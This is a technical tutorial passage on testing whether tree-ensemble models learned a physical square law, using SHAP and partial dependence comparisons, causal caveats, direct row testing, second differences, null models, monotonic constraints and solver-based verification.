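### When accurate models disagree

Training a different kind of model may reveal a bias that every boosted model shares. To measure how much the choice of model affects SHAP values, Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost (another boosting library), random forests and logistic regression on 24 classification datasets. For each test row where all five models predicted the same class, the study computed the rank correlation between each pair of models' SHAP values.

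| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosting libraries | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and a boosting library | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Tree ensemble and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

In 35% of all comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. On census income data, XGBoost usually gave the most weight to marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression gave the most to education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will not close the gap between trees and linear models if the true function contains interactions, because a linear model cannot represent them.

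The models differed more than this suggests. Two models can predict the same class with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, and their correct SHAP values would then be rather different. Logistic regression also averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 82% to 83% for the tree ensembles. The study used different SHAP algorithms for the two kinds of model, which may account for part of the gap between their explanations.

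Another experiment compared XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed and found a correlation of exactly 1. This is weak evidence that retraining has no effect, because a new seed normally changes nothing under XGBoost's default settings, which use every row and feature for each tree.

Like the stability scores for boosted models, these correlations compare only rankings. The resistor engineer can compare the curves themselves by training a spline model on the same data. In the experiment with correlated features, the spline model's PD curve for x2 would have differed visibly from XGBoost's, exposing the bias that a confidence band misses. If both models show a parabola, it is unlikely to be an artifact of the trees' steps and flat tails.

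### Rival shapes

Even if the retrained models all produce U-shaped curves, many different functions have that shape. For example, the least-squares fit of the V-shaped function a + b·|x| to x² on the range from −1 to 1 is |x| − 1/6. It explains 93.75% of the variance of x², and the root mean square difference is only 0.07. A staircase with eight equal-width steps explains 92%, so the V fits the parabola better than a fairly fine tree does.

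| Shape fitted to x² | Variance explained | Rise from 0 to 0.5, as a share of the rise from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 100% | 0.25 |
| \|x\| | 93.75% | 0.5 |
| −cos(πx) | 92.4% | 0.5 |
| x⁴ | 91.8% | 0.06 |

The range of the data also matters. If all the measured currents lie between 0.5 and 1 ampere, a straight line explains 99.3% of the variance of x², so no plot over that range could give much support to a square law.

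The last column of the table suggests a quick test. If the curve follows a + b·|x|^p, halving the current divides the rise by 2^p, so

p = log2 of (rise from 0 to 1) / (rise from 0 to 0.5).

Suppose the curve's value is 0.02 watts at 0 amperes, 0.27 at 0.5 and 0.93 at 1. It rises 0.25 watts between 0 and 0.5 amperes and 0.91 watts between 0 and 1, so p = log₂(0.91/0.25) = 1.86. This is much closer to a square (p = 2) than to a V (p = 1), but a tree-based model's curve is made of steps, and an estimate from three readings depends heavily on where those steps fall.

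A fuller comparison uses the whole curve:

1. Choose the rival shapes before looking at the plot. Cook and colleagues warn that when analysts pick a shape from a PD plot and then fit it to the same data, the usual significance tests become too optimistic.
2. Fit a + b·(shape) to the curve at equally spaced points, once for each rival. Record the typical gap and the value of b, which should be 1 for the one-ohm resistor.
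3. Repeat the fits for each of about 15 retrained models, and note how often the square has the smallest gap and by how much.
4. Simulate the rivals. Keep the real feature values, generate new targets from the V-shaped law with realistic noise, train the same kind of model on them, and fit all the shapes to its curve. Do the same for the square law.

The simulation shows how often a square law would fit the model's curve best if the true relationship were V-shaped. It also accounts for model bias, since the simulated models have the same empty regions and flat tails as the real one. If the square law often fits best in these simulations, a good match in the real model is weak evidence for it.

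The comparison can work when the PD error is well below the gap between the true parabola and the best-fitting V. For 20·(x3 − 0.5)², that gap is typically 0.37. Heiß and colleagues measured a typical PD error for tuned XGBoost of 0.23 with 1,250 rows, which is uncomfortably close to the gap, and 0.09 with 10,000 rows, which is small enough to tell the shapes apart. For x2²/2 with correlated features, the gap is about 0.25, but the typical PD error was still 0.35 with 10,000 rows, so the estimated curve was farther from the true parabola than the best V would be.

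### When the curve shows cause and effect

Even an exact PD curve of the true function need not show what would happen if someone changed the current. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate causal effects from data without an experiment. The average outcome if someone sets the current to x1 is

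the average, over the other features, of E[ heat | x1, other features ].

An accurate model's prediction approximates the term inside the average, so the whole expression is the partial dependence on x1. But the formula gives the causal effect only if the other features meet the back-door criterion. This requires that none of them is an effect of x1 and that together they block every back-door path. A back-door path is a non-causal connection between x1 and the target that starts with an arrow into x1, and it usually runs through a common cause. Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading needs a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram, and a suitable plot such as PD or ICE.

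Suppose the dial that sets the current through the engineer's resistor also controls an unrecorded heater near the sensor. The resistor gives off x1² watts and the heater always gives off half as much, so the data follow 1.5·x1². A model that learns this perfectly has a PD curve of 1.5·x1², but if the engineer changed the current through the resistor without changing the heater's output, the heat would change only by the difference in x1². Retraining, cross-validation and a spline model would all reproduce the factor of 1.5, because the hidden heater affects every row of the data. Recording the heater's output as a feature would solve the problem, as long as it sometimes varies independently of the current.

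Zhao and Hastie describe an equally misleading pattern in a model trained on hospital data, which predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The hospital admitted these patients directly to intensive care, and the better care lowered their risk. The pattern was real under that policy, but using it to send asthmatics home would have endangered them.

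A PD curve may not show a feature's total effect if that feature affects other features. In data on house prices around Boston, prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but the PD curve for distance slopes downward because it holds crime and other local conditions fixed. Zhao and Hastie interpret the curve as a direct effect, meaning that people pay more to live close to work when two districts are otherwise alike. The curve leaves out the effect that distance has on prices by changing those local conditions.

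In the same data, a random forest and two other tree ensembles all predicted prices that hardly changed as air pollution rose to a certain level, then dropped. Because all three agree, the drop is less likely to be an accident of one training algorithm. Something unrecorded could still cause both pollution and low prices, and Zhao and Hastie leave that question open. They stress that PD plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. The engineer can run a randomised experiment by setting the resistor's current to randomly chosen values, leaving the other heater alone, and measuring the heat.

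## What a matching curve proves about the model's behaviour

Even if an experiment confirms the square law and the model's curve matches it, the model may still make errors that the plot hides by averaging, or errors on inputs the plot does not cover. The check's fifth premise is that agreement on the inputs examined extends to those the model will be given.

### A rare exception

Suppose x2 records whether a maintenance switch is on, which it is in 1 row in 1,000 regardless of the current, x1. The model computes x1² exactly, except that a bad reading in the training data produced a leaf that adds 10 watts when the switch is on and the current is above 0.5 amperes. The partial dependence on x1 averages this error over all the rows, so above 0.5 amperes the curve is only 0.01 watts too high. The ordinary steps in a tree ensemble's curve would hide such a small jump.

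A small background sample usually leaves the exception out. The probability that 100 random rows include none with the switch on is 0.999^100, or about 90%. It falls to 37% with 1,000 rows and 5% with 3,000. But a larger sample does not make the exception easier to see, because the average jump only gets closer to its true value of 0.01 watts.

A SHAP dependence plot has a better chance of showing the switch's effect. If the current is uniform between −1 and 1 ampere, a row with the switch on has a SHAP value for current about 3.75 watts above the parabola when the current exceeds 0.5 amperes, and 1.25 watts below it otherwise, even if the background sample contains no rows with the switch on. A plot of 1,000 rows has a 63% chance of including at least one of these points, although the engineer may dismiss a single stray point as an outlier.

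### What one SHAP value can establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study questions about a model's behaviour near one input, such as whether the prediction rises when the current increases slightly from 0.5 amperes. They treat answering such a question with SHAP values as a statistical test. Its sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability of answering "no" when the correct answer is no. The two add up to 1 for someone who guesses.

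Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which is SHAP's local accuracy. Linear means that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the models' attributions. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

1. The background data put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
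2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either answer inside the neighbourhood with freely chosen predictions outside it.

Under these conditions, no test that uses only the attributions at that input can guarantee that its sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks easily meet the second assumption, and tree ensembles with enough leaves can come close enough to it for the argument to hold.

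The resistor example shows how the proof works. For the square law at 0.5 amperes, the prediction is 0.25 and the average prediction is 1/3, so the SHAP value is −0.083. A second model predicts 0.75 − x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 amperes and a constant 0.343 everywhere else. It also predicts 0.25 at 0.5 amperes, and its average is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.343, which is again 1/3, so its SHAP value is the same. But as the current rises from 0.5 amperes, the second model's prediction falls while the square law's rises. A test that uses only the SHAP value can't distinguish the two models. If it answers "rising" with probability q, it is right with probability q for the square law and 1 − q for the second model, and these add up to 1.

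The theorem concerns the attributions at a single input, so a matching curve still has some value. The SHAP dependence plot of the second model would be flat apart from a short falling segment, which is easy to distinguish from a parabola. However, the theorem does show that one SHAP value is not enough to infer the effect of a small change in current without knowing more about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs, which can outperform more complex attribution methods.

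### Whether a thousand points are enough

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine what an explanation adds to the prediction itself. They start with all the functions the user considers possible, such as all trees up to a certain depth. The prediction at one input rules out the functions that predict something else there, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it also restricts predictions at other inputs. This means that, for a random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that the explanation rules out a set of predictions that was still possible given the original prediction alone.

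Interventional SHAP values are provably uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. This is also true for additive models whose one-feature curves are trees of unlimited depth, and for explanations of any finite number of rows.

Even in the additive case, where a SHAP plot shows the feature's own curve, a model can match the parabola at every plotted point and depart from it in between, however many points the engineer plots. Suppose the plot has 1,000 points exactly on the parabola, none of them at 0.123 or 0.777 amperes. A deep enough tree can keep all 1,000 values and still predict anything within its permitted range at those two currents. Each of the two currents gets a leaf too narrow to contain a plotted point, and a small change elsewhere offsets the tiny effect on the average.

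Nobody trains trees like that on purpose, and Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values are informative for single trees of limited depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it cannot fit arbitrary predictions at more than 2^K inputs. In principle, this result covers every finished ensemble, because its trees can be combined into one large tree by placing them one below another. But 500 trees of depth six can produce a tree 3,000 levels deep, and the limit of 2^3000 leaves does not restrict it in practice.

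The reply is much stronger for additive models built from one-split trees. Mayer's additive model of insurance claims has 484 such trees and ten features, so its ten curves have at most 494 steps in total. An engineer who reads the thresholds from the model file and evaluates every step knows the whole function. Checking every case quickly becomes impossible when the model has interactions. Ten features with 300 thresholds each divide the inputs into about 6 × 10^24 cells, and deep trees may give many of them different predictions.

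Training also makes narrow spikes unlikely, because every leaf needs at least one training row, and users can require more. A few rows would still be enough to produce the maintenance-switch leaf. The negative results concern what the user can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability to future research. A thousand points on a parabola can therefore be strong evidence about a shallow model trained in the usual way, but not proof. This assumes an honest model builder, because someone who wants to deceive can design a model whose explanations look harmless.

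### How far a SHAP plot follows the predictions

Günther and colleagues' later work on explanation cards supplies some of the missing information about the model. A card adds statements about an explanation's reliability, such as the lines that show the range of actual changes in prediction. They prove that SHAP values become informative if the card also specifies a region in which the values vary little enough.

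A further theorem bounds how far the model is from being additive in a region, using the variance of each feature's SHAP values among rows with the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most ε for each of the d features, an additive model can match the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²·ε.

In the relay example, where the heat is either 2·x1² or zero depending on a control voltage, this variance averages 0.022 for both features. The theorem gives a limit of 4 × 0.022 ≈ 0.089, which is exactly the variance of the interaction that an additive model misses. With ten features the multiplier is 100, so the limit can be far above the real error. Günther and colleagues therefore also suggest fitting a one-feature curve to each set of SHAP values, adding the curves up and measuring how far the sum is from the model's predictions.

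The measure detects interactions that make a dependence plot misleading, but the mean squared error can be small even when a few rows have large errors. The cards also describe only a row's nearest neighbours in the data. If a row has the maintenance switch off, its neighbours would normally have it off too, so the card would be correct for those rows but would not show the extra 10 watts.

### Evaluating many rows directly

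The engineer can test a claim about the model's predictions by computing ICE curves for several thousand random rows. The engineer then centres each curve at zero current and records its largest difference from x1², instead of judging the plotted curves by eye.

Because the rows are sampled at random, this test can put a limit on the share of all rows that would fail, which a plot does not do. If a share p would fail, the probability that n random rows all pass is (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 rows and no failures, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 row in 1,000 would fail. With 100 rows and no failures, the engineer can only be 95% confident that the share is below 3%. At 41 currents per row, testing 3,000 rows takes 123,000 predictions.

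In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) used a similar test on models that predict whether the ground will spread sideways in an earthquake. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. Kumar varied the strength of shaking for 120 fixed combinations of the other features, and 12 XGBoost models trained without constraints failed for every combination. Their accuracy on test data was between 74% and 84%.

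Direct evaluation of rows detects the relay, wrong scales and most exceptions that affect more than 1 row in 1,000. It can miss rarer exceptions. It can also miss faults between the chosen currents, unless the engineer tests one current between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. The guarantee applies only to rows from the same source as the sample.

Correlated features require two versions of the test. If the model computes a·x1² + (1 − a)·x2² from the readings x1 and x2 of two ammeters, varying x1 alone gives a·x1², which shows how much the model relies on the first ammeter. Varying both readings together gives x1² for every a, which shows that the model follows the law as long as both ammeters work. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) gives a general form of this calculation, the "forward marginal effect", which is the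 change in one row's prediction when one or more features move by chosen amounts.

### Second differences

A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, and the engineer can test this with three predictions for the same row:

f(x + h) − 2·f(x) + f(x − h) = 2h².

For x², the terms in x cancel, which leaves 2h² at every current. With h = 0.5 amperes, the result should always be 0.5 watts. Other shapes give different patterns:

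| Learned function | At x = 0 | At x = 0.25 | At x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| staircase with eight equal leaves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| \|x\| | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x⁴ | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.875 |
| x² + 0.5·x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The staircase passes because h is exactly two steps wide. With h = 0.1, which is narrower than a step, all three predictions often come from one leaf, so the result is zero. Near the edge between the two rightmost leaves, the result is 0.375 or −0.375, when it should be 0.02. For the same reason, Scholbeck and colleagues recommend measuring a tree's response over a distance large enough to cross some splits.

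A wide step also reduces the effect of random error. If the three predictions have independent errors of 0.05 watts, the second difference has an error of about 0.12 watts. That is six times the expected value at h = 0.1, but a quarter of it at h = 0.5. However, a wide step cannot show where a local fault lies, and it leaves fewer positions to test within the range.

The last row of the table shows a fault that second differences miss. Adding a constant or straight line to the function leaves them unchanged, so x² + 0.5·x passes even though it predicts 1.5 watts at 1 ampere and 0.5 watts at −1. The engineer can detect the extra linear term by comparing f(x) with f(−x), or by checking that f(x + h) − f(x − h) equals 4xh.

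The R package *fmeffects* (2023) has a related measure that compares the predictions along a step with a straight line joining the predictions at its two ends. The measure equals 1 for a straight path and can be negative when the line fits worse than a constant. From 0 to 1 ampere, it is 0.625 for x² and 1 for |x|, so it can distinguish the two. But a value of 0.625 only shows that the path bends, because other curves can give the same value.

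### Currents outside the training range

Trees predict a constant beyond their outermost thresholds, so the result of a test there is largely predictable. The test is useful for finding how far beyond those thresholds the error becomes too large. The staircase with 32 equal leaves predicts 0.94 watts for every current above its last threshold. At 1.1 amperes it is 0.27 watts too low. If the engineer can tolerate an error of 0.1 watts, the model is usable only up to about 1.02 amperes.

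Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on data from y = x² plus noise, with x between −5 and 5, and calculated how much the prediction changes when x rises by 1. Between x = 4.5 and x = 5.5, x² rises by 10, but a forest whose prediction stops rising at about 25 gives about half that. They advise against interpreting the effects for x above 4, because those steps end outside the training data.

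If no measurements above 1 ampere exist, the engineer can remove the rows above 0.8 amperes, retrain and test the new model on the removed rows. This test shows how the training method extrapolates, although the tested model is not the one the engineer will deploy.

New data can also fall outside the training data by combining ordinary values in an unusual way. For example, disconnecting the second ammeter gives rows in which x1 is normal and x2 is zero. These rows show whether the model depends on that ammeter, which a test at high currents would not show. Each test covers only the change the engineer thought of, so a model that passes at higher currents may still fail in a hotter room.

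### Planted columns and deliberately wrong models

The engineer can add a column that cannot affect the heat, retrain the model and plot the new column in the same way as the current. A shuffled copy of the current works well because it has the same range and possible thresholds. If its partial dependence varies by 0.05 watts, a bump of 0.05 watts in the real curve is not evidence of a real effect. This test detects overfitting and noise in the plot, but not reliance on a proxy, because the shuffled column carries no information about the current. To test for that, the engineer can add a copy of the current with some noise and see how much of the parabola appears in the copy's curve instead.

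An average absolute SHAP value of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model can depend on a feature whose SHAP values are zero for every realistic row. Interventional SHAP values also use predictions for unrealistic rows, and those predictions can cancel the feature's effect. The problem disappears if the average also covers artificial rows in which each feature is drawn independently. The engineer can create such rows by shuffling every column separately, then compute the SHAP values on the shuffled data.

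The check itself can be tested by running it on deliberately wrong models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing an explanation with those from null models, which keep a model's general structure but lack the mechanism in question. For a tree ensemble, the simplest way to make a null model is to shuffle the target before training. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes this as a data randomisation test, in which explanations of the model trained on shuffled data should look different from those of the model trained on real data.

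A shuffled target leaves no relationship with the current, so the curve should be nearly flat. If the engineer's criterion accepts it as a parabola, the criterion is useless. But a flat curve is easy to reject, and models with plausible faults make a harder test. The engineer can simulate them in the same way as the rival shapes, by planting a wrong law in the data. If training reproduced each law exactly, the results would be:

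| Law planted in the data | Average curve | Second differences in each row | Full curve in each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1² or 0, depending on a relay | pass | fail | fail |
| x1² + 0.5·x1 | fail | pass | fail |
| x1² plus 10 watts above 0.5 A in 1 row in 1,000 | pass | fail if the sample includes such a row | fail if the sample includes such a row |
| x1² up to 1 ampere, constant above | pass | pass | pass |

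All the tests in the table use currents between −1 and 1 ampere, so none can detect the last fault. Real models also have training errors, so the engineer should train perhaps 20 models on each law, including the correct one. The check's sensitivity to these faults is the share of wrong models that fail it, and its specificity is the share of correct models that pass. If the two shares add up to about 1, the check is no better than guessing. Even a good result doesn't show that the check can detect faults the engineer did not plant.

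### Monotonicity on each side of the minimum

A square law falls until the current reaches zero and rises after that. XGBoost can force predictions to rise or fall with a feature, but only in one direction over the feature's whole range. The engineer can instead replace x1 with two columns, one equal to x1 when x1 is positive and zero otherwise, the other equal to −x1 when x1 is negative and zero otherwise. Requiring the prediction to rise with both columns makes every row's curve fall to its lowest point at zero and then rise.

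The constraint removes dips and bumps, including those in regions with little data. It also excludes the product of two ammeter readings, which falls as x1 rises whenever x2 is negative. But |x1|, x1⁴ and a single large step on each side all satisfy it. So do the relay and the maintenance-switch leaf, because adding 10 watts above 0.5 amperes makes the prediction rise. Constraining x1 also does not stop the model from relying partly on x2 for the current.

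When a model is constrained to be monotonic, correct predictions at two points also limit its error between them. If a row's curve is correct at 0.95 and 1 ampere, it must stay between 0.90 and 1 watt over that interval, so its error there cannot exceed 0.1 watts. An unconstrained tree could have a narrow spike in the same interval. Untested intervals like this made SHAP values uninformative for deep trees. The constraint limits the error in them, but only along the rows that the engineer evaluates.

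If the law is correct and data are plentiful, the constraint should reduce accuracy only slightly. But in Kumar's earthquake study, requiring the risk to move in the expected direction with shaking, groundwater depth and distance from a free face, such as a river bank, reduced XGBoost's test accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%. Kumar attributes the drop to patterns in the data that conflict with the physical rules. The unconstrained model may have used shaking as a stand-in for location or some other unrecorded condition, which would help on test sites from the same earthquake but perhaps not elsewhere.

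### Searching every leaf

A tree ensemble divides its inputs into finitely many regions and makes the same prediction throughout each one, so a program can look for a fault without sampling. Kumar converts each tree into nested if-then statements and passes them to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true. The solver either finds an input that breaks a stated rule or proves that none exists within the chosen range.

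Kumar tested four rules on models trained with data from 7,291 sites after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake:

- Groundwater deeper than 5 metres rules out a prediction of spreading.
- Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- Sites more than 2.5 km from a free face are safe under weak shaking.
- Sites that are also flat are safe under the same conditions.

The unconstrained XGBoost model, with 100 trees of depth five, broke all four rules, and the solver found each violation within a second. In one violation, the model predicted a 54% chance of spreading at a site far from a free face under weak shaking. Only four sites in the data met those conditions, and none had spread. The constrained XGBoost model satisfied only the shaking rule, because a monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not the level of the prediction.

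SHAP values did not make the groundwater fault obvious. For an input with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model predicted spreading with 91% confidence. Groundwater had the smallest SHAP value of the four features, −0.12 on the log-odds scale. This value correctly describes the model, which lowers the predicted risk only slightly when it should lower it decisively. Ranking features by the size of their SHAP values therefore draws attention away from a feature whose effect is too small.

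For the resistor, the engineer can divide the range of currents into short intervals and write a rule for each. Between 0.60 and 0.61 amperes, the square law gives 0.36 to 0.37 watts, so the rule might be that every prediction there must lie between 0.26 and 0.47 watts. The solver would find the maintenance-switch leaf no matter how rare it is in the data.

Large ensembles can be too hard to search completely. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) explain in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. When their program, Veritas, cannot find the exact answer, it gives upper and lower limits on the model's output, which are sometimes enough to prove that the model follows a rule.

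The search covers only the rules and ranges someone has written down. It also treats every combination of values within the range as possible, so for a model with two ammeters it might report a fault at readings of −1 and 0.9 amperes. The engineer can exclude such pairs by adding the condition that the readings differ by at most 0.001 amperes.
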